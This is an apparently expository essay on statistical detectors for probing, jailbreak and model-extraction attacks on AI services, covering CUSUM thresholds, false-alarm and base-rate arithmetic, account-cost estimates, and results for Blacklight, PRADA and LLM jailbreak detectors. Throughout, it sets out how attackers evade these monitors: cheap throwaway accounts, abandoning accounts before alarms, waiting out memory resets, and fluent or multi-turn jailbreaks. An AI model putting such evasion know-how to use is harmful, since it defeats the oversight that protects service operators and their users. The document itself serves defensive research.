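Many online services require a phone number for each account and text a code to it. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced an index of the daily prices that fraudsters pay to get around this check on more than 500 platforms. Sellers typically charge less than 30 US cents for a throwaway number, according to The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025) gives average prices of 8 cents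 for Facebook, 11 for LinkedIn and 12 for Amazon. If accounts with an AI company cost 30 cents each, 310 of them would cost $93.

An attacker can do even better by abandoning each account before an alarm is likely. At ten queries per account, the attack needs 1,000 accounts and $300, and only about 33 of those accounts would trigger an alarm.

Making accounts more expensive strengthens the detector without changing its statistics. The attacker needs hundreds of accounts while an honest customer usually needs one, so a cost of $20 per account would raise the attacker's bill from $93 to $6,200. Identity checks appear to raise the price of accounts. The University of Cambridge reports that fake accounts are nearly as cheap to verify in the United States and Britain as in Russia, and attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID.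 Identity checks also inconvenience honest customers, and they do little against someone who steals accounts that have already passed them.

The price of accounts is a weaker obstacle for a well-funded attacker. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic disclosed averaged about 670 exchanges per account. If Anthropic had closed each account after 32 exchanges, the same 16 million exchanges would have required half a million accounts, which would cost $150,000 at 30 cents per account. A laboratory that trains large models could afford that, although opening that many accounts without attracting attention would be harder.

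### A thousand false alarms a day

A detector that averages a million queries between false alarms would raise about 1,000 of them a day on a service that handles a billion queries daily. If a person spent ten minutes on each, the company would need about 20 full-time reviewers just to handle the false alarms.

Raising γ a thousandfold, to a billion, cuts false alarms to about one a day. The threshold rises from 13.8 to 20.7, and the first-order delay grows by only half, from 32 queries to 48. The change adds nothing to the defender's costs and is well worth making against a 10,000-query attack, but not against 20-query attacks, because the share caught in time falls from 21% to 3%.

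A large mean time between false alarms doesn't guarantee a small chance of one in a given interval, as *Performance Bounds for Finite Moving Average Change Detection* (2017), a paper on satellite navigation, points out. For example, a rule that accuses half of all users at their first query and the rest after two million has a mean of about a million queries. CUSUM avoids this problem because its false alarms arrive almost at random, but other detectors may not. It is safer to cap the chance of a false alarm in any stretch of a chosen length, as Tartakovsky and colleagues also do.

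The thousandfold improvement holds only if every normal user has a flag rate of 1%. For honest users with a rate of 2%, such as the toxicologists mentioned earlier, the same rise in the threshold makes false alarms only about a hundred times rarer. As the defender raises γ, these users account for a growing share of the remaining false alarms.

### Most flagged accounts are innocent

Suppose that one account in 100,000 is probing, and that the detector catches 90% of probing accounts and flags 0.1% of benign ones. This false-positive rate is roughly what a γ of a million gives if each account sends 1,000 queries. Among ten million accounts, 100 belong to probers, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags about 10,000 benign accounts, so only about one in 112 flagged accounts, or less than 1%, belongs to a prober.

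Perfect recall would hardly help, because the 100 guilty accounts would still make up less than 1% of the 10,100 flagged. For half of the flagged accounts to be guilty, the company would have to cut the false-positive rate to about one in 110,000 benign accounts.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about computer break-ins. He imagined a small office network that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so only two records in 100,000 are signs of an intrusion. If a detector catches all of them and also flags one in 100,000 innocent records, about two-thirds of its alarms are genuine. If it flags one in 1,000 innocent records, only about 2% are. Axelsson acknowledged that his figures were guesses, but whenever attacks are rare, the false-alarm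 rate limits a detector's usefulness far more than its recall does.

Axelsson also believed that a security officer who kept finding nothing would soon learn to ignore all alarms, even if there were few enough to investigate. He noted that security workers have long known that the best time to get around an electronic alarm is during the day, when staff are used to false alarms and more likely to be lax.

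### Limiting the share of false accusations

A cap on false alarms for each account limits how many innocent users the company flags, but not what proportion of flagged users are innocent. The expected value of that proportion is the false discovery rate. Halme and Koivunen explain how to control it in a Bayesian model, where each account has a known chance of turning to probing. If the company flags an account only when the probability that it is probing reaches 95%, then on average at most 5% of flagged accounts are innocent. The threshold stays the same however many accounts there are. Rarer campaigns have a lower prior probability, so flagging them takes more evidence. If campaigns were 1,000 times rarer, the careless prober could send about 16 more queries before the alarm.

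Nobody knows that prior probability with any confidence, and the problem is much harder without it. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that every detector with a finite mean time between false alarms has a worst-case false discovery rate of 100%. Suppose that nobody is probing and that the company waits for its first alarm before it reports anything. Making false alarms rarer delays the first one, but it will still come eventually, and every account in the report will be innocent.

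Their way out is a measure called error over patience, which divides the false discovery rate by the average length of monitoring. Suppose a company wants at most 10% of its accusations to be false and expects to monitor for 10,000 rounds, in each of which every account sends one query. It needs an error over patience of at most α = 0.1/10,000, or one in 100,000. The procedure gives each of the K accounts an e-detector, M. It then finds the largest number k for which at least k accounts have

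M ≥ K / (αk),

and flags the k accounts with the highest values.

With a million accounts and only one prober, M has to reach 10¹¹, which takes the careless prober about 59 queries to first order. If 100 accounts are probing and the evidence against all of them is strong, M has to reach only 10⁹ for each, which takes about 48 queries. The threshold is lower because one mistake among 100 accusations makes only 1% of them false. The accounts need not behave independently, but each e-detector must remain valid when the decision to stop also uses data from the other accounts. This condition matters because a news story or a change to the model can affect thousands of accounts at once.

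A company might care more about the accounts it leaves open. *Compound Sequential Change-point Detection in Parallel Data Streams* (Chen and Li, 2019) considers streams that the operator shuts off permanently once it detects a change, much as a company bans accounts. The paper's procedure caps the expected proportion of changed streams among those still running and, within that cap, keeps the normal ones running as long as possible. It's also Bayesian, so it needs the prior probability, which is hard to obtain. If only one account in 100,000 belongs to a prober, the company would meet a 1% cap without banning anyone, so it would have to set the cap according to how much damage one prober can do.

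### Honest users who look like probers

All these guarantees depend on a description of normal use, which can be badly wrong if it comes from a test set of tidy questions. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) examined detectors that look for jailbreaks in a language model's internal activity. They set the thresholds to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions, then ran the detectors on prompts from real users. One detector flagged 12% to 27% of the real prompts, depending on which of four older open models it was monitoring.

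A sequential detector will give far too many false alarms if the company underestimates the normal flag rate. If the company believes the rate is 1% when it is really 5%, a detector built to give one false alarm every million queries will give one every several hundred.

Setting the threshold on real traffic solves that problem, but the detectors then miss more attacks. When Tehabsim and colleagues did so with a target of 1% false positives, none of the four internal detectors flagged more than 42% of attack prompts on average across 12 types of jailbreak. On the two Llama models, they flagged essentially none of the prompts from one type, which adds a string of odd characters to a request. Adding up verdicts can't expose a prober who uses this type, because their queries are flagged no more often than anyone else's. A much simpler check for improbable text caught all of these prompts, so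 the remedy is to compute the score from more than one kind of classifier.

Harmless prompts about dangerous subjects can also cause false alarms. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) found that safety filters wrongly flagged historical or medical questions containing terms such as "bomb" and "Nazi party". *SelfGuard* (2026) tested detectors on 218 harmless image-and-text queries reworded to include alarming expressions, and the best detector still flagged 18% of them. If a security researcher's prompts were all flagged at that rate, the researcher would be almost indistinguishable from the prober with a 20% flag rate, and the CUSUM would raise an alarm after about 37 queries. A higher threshold would only delay the alarm, because the researcher's CUSUM score would tend to keep rising.

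Rewording a prompt can be enough to change a classifier's verdict. Punjabi (2026), in *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, had five production classifiers (Granite Guardian, WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4) judge paraphrases of 150 harmless prompts from two collections designed to sound harmful. At their default settings, the classifiers rejected between 5% and 92% of the harmless paraphrases. These prompts were unusually difficult, so the figures don't measure how many ordinary customers would be flagged. They do show that a developer who spends an afternoon testing different wordings of a prompt on a sensitive subject may have harmless versions rejected.

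Punjabi also tried a correction that used the scores of each prompt's paraphrases to set a separate threshold for that prompt. If a prompt is harmless, its score should be equally likely to take any rank among those of its paraphrases. The correction reduced false positives to between 11% and 23%, but the share of real jailbreaks that the classifiers detected fell from between 36% and 100% to between 10% and 42%.

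After the correction, four of the five classifiers detected only 10% to 14% of jailbreaks, so they flagged attacks about as often as they flagged harmless prompts that sounded harmful. D is then close to zero, and no sequential detector could use those flags to tell the two kinds of user apart. Llama Guard 4 kept its detection rate at 42%. With γ at a million, that would give a first-order delay of 44 to 156 queries, depending on where its false positive rate fell between 11% and 23%. Punjabi suggests using the correction to identify classifiers that respond to meaning as well as wording.

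Similarity between queries is no more reliable as a sign of probing. The near-identical queries that reveal an attack on an image model are routine for a developer testing a prompt, who may send hundreds of them, and for a company that runs the same template on every invoice it receives.

### When normal traffic changes

Even an accurate description of normal use goes out of date. A disease outbreak may lead millions of people to ask about viruses, or an update to the classifier may make it flag more queries. If the normal flag rate rose from 1% to 2% overnight, a service with a billion queries a day would go from about 1,000 false alarms daily to tens of thousands. The alarms would reflect a real change in the flag rate, but not misuse by the accounts flagged. The company can guard against this by comparing each account with other accounts at the same hour, although a rise caused by a large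 attack would then be harder to detect.

Attacks also change over time. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless queries collected over ten months of 2023. A classifier trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. Piet and colleagues then retrained a classifier every week on its own verdicts, with no new human labels. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%. Retraining worked because popular jailbreaks evolved slowly, and the researchers warn that it fails against completely new ones.

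Retraining also changes the meaning of the score. The values +3.00 and −0.21 come from the classifier's flag rates, so the company has to measure those rates again after every update. Otherwise, the running total will mix evidence from two different classifiers as though they were the same.

### Review, delay or ban

How many false alarms a company can tolerate depends on what it does to the accused. With few hackers among many users, acting on every signal is costly and ignoring the signals makes the system useless, as *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* puts it. That paper analyses policies that make the operator wait before responding. A running score offers another compromise, since the company can attach a mild response to a low threshold and a severe one to a high threshold. For the careless prober and a billion queries a day, one such scheme might look like this:

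| Response | γ | Threshold | First-order delay | 20-query attacks reached in time | False alarms per day, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic review by a stronger classifier | 1,000 | 6.9 | 16 queries | 71% | 1,000,000 |
| Slower service | 100,000 | 11.5 | 27 queries | 38% | 10,000 |
| Ban | 1,000,000,000 | 20.7 | 48 queries | 3% | 1 |

Human staff could not do a million reviews a day, but software may be able to, because the stronger classifier has to read only a small part of the traffic. Honest users need not notice the reviews. Automated review is also the only one of the three responses that reaches most of the short attacks before they succeed.

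Review also eases the base-rate problem. In the earlier example, the detector flagged 90 guilty accounts and about 10,000 innocent ones. A second check with the same error rates would keep 81 of the guilty and about ten of the innocent, so 89% of the accounts still flagged would be guilty. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both react to the word "bomb", the historian who fails one will probably fail the other. The second check should therefore use different information, such as the model's answers or the customer's known occupation.

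Slowing an account down gives a reviewer more time to act, though the detector still needs the same number of queries. At one query a minute, a 10,000-query attack takes about a week. In tests of a defended chatbot, *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) found that limiting requests from each internet address cut off multi-step probes in three categories of attack before they could succeed. The designers had expected the limit to make no difference in those categories. Their probes followed a script, however, whereas a patient attacker could wait or switch to another address.

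Banning an account does the most harm when the suspicion is wrong, because a business may have built its product on that account. A ban is also least effective against someone who can buy another account for 30 cents. It makes most sense as a last step, after a review has confirmed the suspicion, and for accounts that are expensive to replace.

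## What did the first detectors, for image classifiers and copied models, achieve?

The first detectors for probing, built between 2018 and 2023 mainly for image classifiers, looked for evidence in how queries relate to one another, especially in the near-copies that an image attacker sends. Their builders had no safety classifier that reads one query at a time, so they could not add up its verdicts as the worked examples so far have done.

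### Distance to the nearest earlier queries

Chen and colleagues designed their 2019 detector for a service where every user has an account. For each account, the detector stores recent queries as lists of 256 numbers, produced by a small neural network called a similarity encoder. The encoder is trained to give nearly the same numbers to a picture and a slightly rotated, shifted or brightened copy, and very different numbers to different pictures. Comparing raw pixels would be simpler, but an attacker could easily hide the resemblance with a small rotation, which changes nearly every pixel.

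When a new image arrives, the detector finds the k stored images nearest to it and averages the distances. If the average falls below a threshold, the detector flags the query and the company closes the account. Chen and colleagues chose k = 50. A larger k allows a higher threshold, which is harder to evade, but the benefit levelled off at about 50. The detector also can't flag anything until it has stored k queries, so a larger k delays the first possible flag.

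Chen and colleagues tested their detector on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten categories. They set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the training images if someone sent them all in random order. At that rate, an honest customer would lose their account after about a thousand queries, and they acknowledged that a real service might need a lower rate.

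### What the number of detections measures

The attacks still succeeded with the detector in place. Chen and colleagues let the attacker open a new account after each detection, and they counted the detections until the attacker had an adversarial example. The attacker loses an account at each detection, so the count shows how many accounts are lost in an attack.

| Attack | Runs that succeeded | Queries | Detections | Share of possible detections |
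|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 | 100% |
| Boundary Attack | 100% | 14,720 | 288 | 100% |
| NES with varied brightness | 55% | 13,500 | 264 | 100% |
| NES with a learned disguise | 76% | 13,400 | 97 | 37% |
| Boundary Attack with a learned disguise | 61% | 34,200 | 240 | 36% |
| Substitute model | 14% | 8,192 | 82 | 51% |

NES is the search by slight variations described earlier. The Boundary Attack starts from a picture the model already puts in the attacker's chosen category and moves it towards the original picture without leaving that category. The learned disguise used a second neural network to alter each query so that it looked different but kept its category. The substitute-model attack trained a substitute on the target model's answers.

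The last column follows from a point in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2022). The paper applied the same detector to attackers who make a classifier do a different job, such as sorting medical images with a model trained on everyday objects. Each detection empties the detector's memory, and it must store another 50 queries before it can flag one, so it can make at most one detection for every 51 queries.

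Dividing 325,200 by 51 gives about 6,376, so the detector caught NES at every opportunity. It also caught the Boundary Attack and NES under varied brightness at every opportunity. It detected the varied-brightness version far fewer times than plain NES only because that version sent fewer queries, as Chen and colleagues had cut the number of samples it took at each step. But the detector missed nearly two-thirds of its opportunities to catch the learned disguise.

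The substitute model has the lowest count, but most of its runs failed. If the failed runs used as many accounts as the successful ones, each success would take about 590 accounts. NES with the learned disguise was therefore probably the cheapest attack. At the 30 cents per account used earlier, its 97 accounts would cost $29, on top of about $20 for queries at Google's image-recognition prices at the time. The detector more than doubled the cost of the attack, but the total was still under $50.

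Against strongly altered queries, the detector with the encoder made four to eight times as many detections as a version that compared pixels. For the learned disguise, the pixel version made only 12 detections.

### Fingerprints shared across accounts

Li, Shan and colleagues (2022) built *Blacklight*, a detector that compares each query with everyone's earlier queries, so an attacker gains nothing from opening a new account. The main difficulty was speed, because comparing one photograph pixel by pixel with a million others took 23 minutes on their server.

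Blacklight reduces each image to a fingerprint of 50 numbers. It first rounds the pixel values coarsely, which removes most tiny changes. It then puts the values in one row and slides a window along it. For small images the window is 20 values wide, so a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, gives 3,053 overlapping windows. A cryptographic hash function turns each window into a number that looks random and changes completely if any value in the window changes. Blacklight sorts these numbers and keeps the top 50.

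Nearly identical images share most of their windows after rounding, and so most of their fingerprint, while unrelated images share almost none of it. Blacklight flags a query if more than 25 of the 50 numbers in its fingerprint match those of any stored image. The company mixes secret random values into the rounding and the hashing, so attackers can't calculate the fingerprints of their own queries.

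Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against eight attacks on four tasks, ranging from handwritten digits to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories. Blacklight detected every attack before it succeeded. It first detected seven of them after two to eight queries on average, and the eighth, the Boundary Attack, after 18 to 42.

Blacklight refuses flagged queries but leaves the account open. No attack succeeded against this defence within 100,000 queries. Without a defence, the same attacks succeeded 89% to 100% of the time on CIFAR-10. The result for handwritten digits is less impressive, because one of the attacks succeeded only 1% of the time even without Blacklight.

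Refusing flagged queries stops an attack only if the detector flags nearly all of the attacker's queries. Blacklight flagged at least 96% of the queries in every attack except the Boundary Attack, where it flagged 64% to 95%. In the first version of the Blacklight paper, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) tested the 2019 detector against attackers who switched accounts. It flagged only 1.0% to 1.8% of their queries, and 78% to 100% of the attacks succeeded.

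That comparison understates how well the 2019 detector recognised attacks. It could flag at most one query in 51, or 2.0%, because it clears its memory after each detection. The main weakness was the assumption that closing an account would stop the attacker. In one example from the 2022 paper, an attacker received 322 answers and had six queries rejected, and replacing an account after each rejection would cost $1.80 in total, at 30 cents per account.

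Blacklight also detects short attacks well, because a single matching pair is enough to flag a query. Li and colleagues simulated more efficient attackers by keeping only some of the queries from recorded attacks. With 50 queries left, Blacklight detected every run of four attacks and 89% of Boundary Attack runs. With ten left, its detection rate ranged from 100% for one attack to 31% for a version of NES that sees only category labels.

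Blacklight's false-positive rate was below 0.1% on the test images for the four tasks. Li and colleagues also collected photographs from Flickr, 80,000 for each of 20 search terms. After they removed exact duplicates, Blacklight flagged between 0.03% and 1.01% of the photographs, depending on the search term, with the highest rate for pictures of snails. They cite a figure of 300 million images a day for Facebook's content moderation. At that volume, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would mean 300,000 wrongly refused images a day, and nearly all refusals would be mistakes because attacks are rare.

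The memory has to be large as well as fast. A million fingerprints take up about 2 GB, and Li and colleagues expected a company to clear them every day or two. An attacker could stop after each refusal and wait for the next reset, but with daily resets, the fastest attack in the 2020 tests would have taken 1,092 days.

### Detecting attempts to copy a model

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) addressed model extraction. The attacks it studied began with natural or random images, then switched to synthetic queries designed to reveal as much as possible about the model. Several attacks created these queries by changing earlier images by a fixed amount.

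PRADA analyzes each customer's queries separately. It measures the distance from each new query to the nearest earlier query that the model put in the same category. In ordinary use, these distances roughly follow a normal distribution. An attacker who always changes images by the same amount produces many distances of nearly the same size, which appear as spikes in the distribution.

PRADA measures the fit with the Shapiro–Wilk test, which gives a score W between 0 and 1. A score near 1 means the distances fit the bell curve well. Once PRADA has more than 100 distances, it removes those more than three standard deviations from the mean and calculates W. It repeats the calculation after every query and raises the alarm if W falls below a threshold.

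With a threshold of 0.96, PRADA raised no false alarms on a model that recognizes handwritten digits. It detected two attacks after 120 and 130 queries and a third after 5,560. The first two began with 100 natural images, so PRADA detected them only 20 and 30 queries after they switched to synthetic images. The third sent about 5,000 random images before changing its strategy. All three attacks were therefore well under way before their queries changed in a way PRADA could detect. Juuti and colleagues considered the long delay for the third attack acceptable because that attack was slow to learn anything useful.

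Traffic signs were harder. Juuti and colleagues had to lower the threshold to 0.87 to avoid false alarms. PRADA then caught three attacks after 430, 550 and 5,020 queries but missed a fourth, because its large changes happened to produce distances that fit the bell curve. With the threshold raised to 0.94, PRADA caught the fourth attack after 440 queries, but this setting would cause many false alarms for a self-driving car, which sends a series of similar pictures as it approaches each sign.

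PRADA's false-positive rate of zero is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Juuti and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same simulated customers on whom they reported the rate. The test was also too small. For the digit model, the customers sent 90,000 queries in all. Even with a threshold chosen in advance, a detector that averages one false alarm every 30,000 queries would have about a 5% chance of raising none in 90,000. The test therefore can't show whether PRADA would average a million queries between false alarms, as the earlier examples assumed.

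PRADA also depends on how attackers make their queries. *D-ADD* (2025) notes that PRADA's assumption suits attacks that mix natural and synthetic images, and considers protection against the latest extraction attacks unsolved. An attacker who has plenty of ordinary images may not need synthetic ones, and their queries might not produce any spikes. Distillation of language models raises the same difficulty.

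Later detectors made copying a model only slightly more expensive. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) reports that a detector called SEAT could force an attacker to use as many as 65 accounts to steal one model. At 30 cents each, the accounts would cost about $20.

### Fixed thresholds with a memory

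The 2019 detector and Blacklight each compare a single measurement with a fixed limit, as a Shewhart chart does. The measurement depends on earlier queries, but neither detector keeps a running score, so ten queries in a row that fall just short of the limit have no more effect than one. None of the first detectors is a sequential test like Wald's or Page's.

PRADA is closer to a sequential test, because each query adds to the evidence. But it repeats a test designed for a single use on a fixed sample, and its threshold doesn't correspond to any known mean time between false alarms. It also lacks CUSUM's floor at zero, so in a stolen account with thousands of honest queries, the first synthetic queries would be a small part of the sample and would hardly change W.

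Waiting for a full memory also delays detection. When Li and colleagues tested the two older detectors on searches for adversarial examples, the 2019 detector raised an alarm after 52 to 54 queries and PRADA after 111 to 115. Nearly all of this delay was built into the designs, because the 2019 detector can't raise an alarm before the 51st query and PRADA needs more than 100 distances first. An attacker who moved to a new account every 50 queries would avoid both.

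A company could combine similarity with a true sequential test by feeding Blacklight's flags into CUSUM. Suppose Blacklight flags 0.1% of an honest account's queries and 97% of an attacker's. Each flag then adds ln(0.97/0.001), or 6.9, to the score, and each unflagged query subtracts 3.5. With the threshold at 13.8, three flags in a row raise an alarm. If the company closed accounts only after such an alarm, false alarms would be at least a million queries apart on average, instead of about a thousand if it acted on a single flag, and an attacker would gain only two more queries.

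This calculation again assumes that an honest user's flags are independent. A shop with a fixed security camera sends nearly identical images one after another, so its score would pass any threshold within minutes.

### The trade-off between detection and false positives

Hooda and colleagues tried to work out mathematically how many attack queries a similarity detector can catch at a given false-positive rate. They began with a simplified detector that rounds each of an image's d pixel values to the nearest whole number and flags the image if all the rounded values match those of an earlier image. The attacker adds random noise with standard deviation β to each pixel value of an image.

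Let q be the chance that the noise moves a value by less than half a rounding step, which is 2Φ(0.5/β) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If α_fp is the false-positive rate, the share of attack queries that the detector can catch, α_det, has this upper limit:

α_det ≤ 1 − (1 − q^d)(1 − α_fp).

The paper prints (1 − q)^d where the formula should have 1 − q^d. The printed term is the chance that every value moves too far, although a single one is enough to avoid a match. The printed limit is still true, but for realistic images it is so close to 100% that it is almost uninformative. The corrected version above follows from the previous line of the paper's proof.

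For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072. If the detector has no false positives and β is 0.10, it can catch at most 99.8% of the attacker's queries. If β rises to 0.15, the limit falls to 7%. Allowing a false-positive rate of 1% raises the limit only to 8%. In this model, the spread of the attacker's queries matters far more than the false-positive rate the company will accept. But attackers can't spread their queries indefinitely, because larger variations give them a poorer estimate of which direction to move in.

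Hooda and colleagues also proved a theorem for a broad class of similarity measures. Suppose the measured distance between two images is always between K_L and K_U times their true distance, and let M be the average true distance between two natural images. The detection rate can't exceed the probability that the total size of the attacker's noise is at most

(K_U / K_L) × M / (1 − α_fp).

This limit is too loose to be much use in practice. K_U/K_L is at least 1, so the limit falls noticeably below 100% only when the noise is about as large as the difference between two unrelated photographs. In the attacks that Li and colleagues measured, consecutive queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than two such photographs. For noise that small, the theorem doesn't rule out near-perfect detection with no false positives.

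Hooda and colleagues tested the similarity measures from Blacklight and PIHA, which uses a different kind of image hash, on a million images sampled from each of two collections. Catching more attack queries always produced more false positives, and the trade-off grew worse as the attacker's queries spread out.

The false-positive rate in the general theorem is the chance that two unrelated images match. This rate can be misleadingly small because a service compares each query with many stored images. With a million stored images, it would flag about 0.1% of honest queries even if only one pair in a billion matched by accident. A larger memory catches attackers who wait longer between queries, but it also makes each honest query more likely to match by accident.

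In 2023, Feng, Hooda and colleagues showed that adaptive attackers could defeat the existing detectors of this kind.

### Adding the time pattern of the model's outputs

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, June 2026) presents a detector designed to distinguish attackers from honest users who send similar images. It uses the model's outputs as well as the queries. When an honest user sends images from a security camera, the model's confidence in its answers may vary from one image to the next, but Lee, Fang and Chang expect no pattern over time. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the confidence tends to drift as the attack progresses.

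The detector first groups similar queries, using a method like Blacklight's but with coarser rounding and more randomness. Once a group contains 15 queries, the detector looks up the probability that the model assigned, for each image in the group, to the category it gave the first image. It then applies the Ljung–Box test to these probabilities, which checks whether values in a series are correlated with earlier ones. If the p-value is below 0.025, the detector treats the group as an attack. The company can use these probabilities even if it shows customers only the category.

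Lee and colleagues tested the detector on five attacks. They inserted the first 50 queries of each attack run into a stream of 5,000 ordinary images and 2,000 stills from video cameras. Their headline figures are a true-positive rate (the share of attack queries flagged) of 1.00, against 0.97 for earlier work, and a false-positive rate of 0.06 against 0.42. The first comparison comes from CIFAR-10 and the second from ImageNet. The full averages are as follows:

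| Detector | CIFAR-10, true positives | CIFAR-10, false positives | ImageNet, true positives | ImageNet, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New detector | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Blacklight, default settings | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| Blacklight, tuned | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.00 |

The new detector is better than Blacklight with its default settings on both collections. Tuning Blacklight removed its false positives, but the tuned version missed a third of the attack queries on CIFAR-10 and nearly half on ImageNet.

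The false-positive rate of 0.42 is not directly comparable with the rate of under 0.1% that Li and colleagues reported, because Lee and colleagues define the rate as the share of flagged queries that were benign. This share depends on how common attacks are, so it could be much higher than 0.06 in real traffic. Lee and colleagues also included camera stills to make the task difficult, and these caused most of Blacklight's false positives in the new test.

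Lee and colleagues shuffled the camera stills in this test, which would remove any pattern over time and make the test easier for the new detector. A second test used successive stills. For each collection, they prepared 100 attack sequences and 300 benign ones, each with 50 images. The new detector flagged all the attacks and none of the benign sequences. Blacklight, at its default settings, also flagged every attack, but it flagged at least 96 of the 100 camera sequences too.

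A car approaching a traffic sign might be a harder case. As the sign grows in the picture, the model's confidence may rise steadily, which could look like the drift in an attack. Lee and colleagues didn't test this.

The new detector is slower than Blacklight. It identified attacks after an average of 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. When an attack needs thousands of queries, this small delay is worth accepting for fewer false alarms, but an attack that needs only ten would end before the detector ran its first time-pattern test.

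This detector also relies on fixed thresholds. It repeats the Ljung–Box test as a group of similar queries grows, and with a cut-off of 0.025, about 2.5% of series with no pattern fail each time. A camera that sends images all day gives the test thousands of chances to raise a false alarm, and sequences of 50 images are too short to show how often that would happen. E-detectors can control false alarms during continuous checking, but someone would first have to design one for the model's outputs.

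## Does change detection work on prompts and conversations with language models?

Several recent detectors for language models use CUSUM, unlike the first detectors for image classifiers. They apply it to the tokens (words or pieces of words) of one prompt or the turns of one conversation, which are much shorter streams than an account's history. An alarm can then stop a single attack while it is under way. The designer still has to choose which score the detector adds up, and Xie points out that no single score suits every use of a language model.

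### Tokens within one prompt

In some jailbreaks, the attacker appends an adversarial suffix to a request that the model would refuse. The suffix is a string of tokens that a program has optimised to make the model comply. Early suffixes looked like gibberish, so a filter could catch them by their perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. Newer programs also optimise for fluency, so the perplexity of the whole prompt is unremarkable.

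Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, try to detect where the suffix begins. Their detector, CPD Online, tracks the model's uncertainty as it reads. Before each token, the model assigns a probability p to every token that could come next. The entropy of these probabilities, −Σ p ln p, is zero if the model is certain and 2.08 if it divides the probability equally among eight tokens. They observed that ordinary requests, harmful or not, have about the same entropy as the system prompt, the operator's fixed instructions that precede the user's text. An optimised suffix often raises the entropy and keeps it high.

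The detector works in four steps:

1. It computes the entropy at each token of the system prompt and takes the median, μ. The spread, σ, is 1.4826 times the median distance from μ.
2. It converts the entropy H at each of the user's tokens to Z = (H − μ)/σ.
3. It runs a CUSUM on the Z values, in place of log-likelihood ratios, and raises an alarm when the score W reaches a threshold h.
4. After an alarm, it looks back to the last token at which W was zero, and takes the next token as the start of the suffix.

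The model already computes these probabilities, so the detector adds almost no computation and needs no training. Only someone with access to the probabilities, normally the operator, can run it.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested CPD Online on six open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they used 1,012 benign prompts and 1,012 attack prompts from five search programs. They chose benign prompts whose perplexity matched that of the fluent attacks, so the perplexity of the whole prompt separated attacks from benign prompts only about as well as chance, with an AUC of 0.46 to 0.51. They mainly compared CPD Online with windowed perplexity, which flags a prompt if any short stretch of it is improbable enough. The table gives F1 scores, which combine recall with precision, the share of flagged prompts that are attacks. Flagging every prompt would give an F1 score of 0.67.

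| Model | Best windowed perplexity, F1 | CPD Online, F1 | CPD Online, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

On LLaMA-2-7B, about 20% of the prompts that triggered the alarm were benign. With the F1 of 0.82, this implies that the detector flagged roughly 85% of the attacks and 22% of the benign prompts. The benign prompts were unusual by design, but a company still couldn't refuse prompts on this evidence alone. Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest using CPD Online to decide which prompts to send to a slower safety classifier. In a test with 724 attacks among 17,297 prompts, this reduced the workload of the first version of Llama Guard by 42% without lowering F1.

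The detector did worse on unfamiliar attacks. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues set the threshold without one of the five attack families and then tested on that family, the average F1 fell to between 0.45 and 0.49. F1 drops when attacks are scarce, which explains much of the fall. A detector that catches 81% of attacks and flags 19% of benign prompts has an F1 of 0.81 when there are equal numbers of each, but only 0.58 with 200 attacks and 1,012 benign prompts. More worryingly, windowed perplexity matched or slightly outperformed CPD Online, which had previously done better.

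CPD Online also responds to the suffix rather than to the harmful content, so a jailbreak that a person writes in ordinary prose may cause no detectable change in entropy. Perplexity filters have the same weakness. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested one on 100 fluent jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources, and the filter detected none of them at any of five thresholds.

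A company could feed CPD Online's flags into a second CUSUM for the whole account. If each attempt in a search had an 85% chance of a flag and each honest query a 22% chance, D would be 0.90, and the first-order delay with γ at a million would be about 15 queries. This estimate again assumes independent flags, which would not hold for a customer who always writes unusual text. It also assumes that the attacker searches on the deployed model, not an open one.

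### Turns within one conversation

In a multi-turn jailbreak, the user begins with harmless questions and moves towards the forbidden one in small steps. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector designed to raise an alarm before the model complies. At each turn, it measures the model's internal activity just before the answer along five directions that earlier research had linked to refusals, and adds 64 features of its own. A small network turns the result into a risk score r between 0 and 1. Yan and colleagues trained this network to predict the share of three safety classifiers that would label the model's answer harmful.

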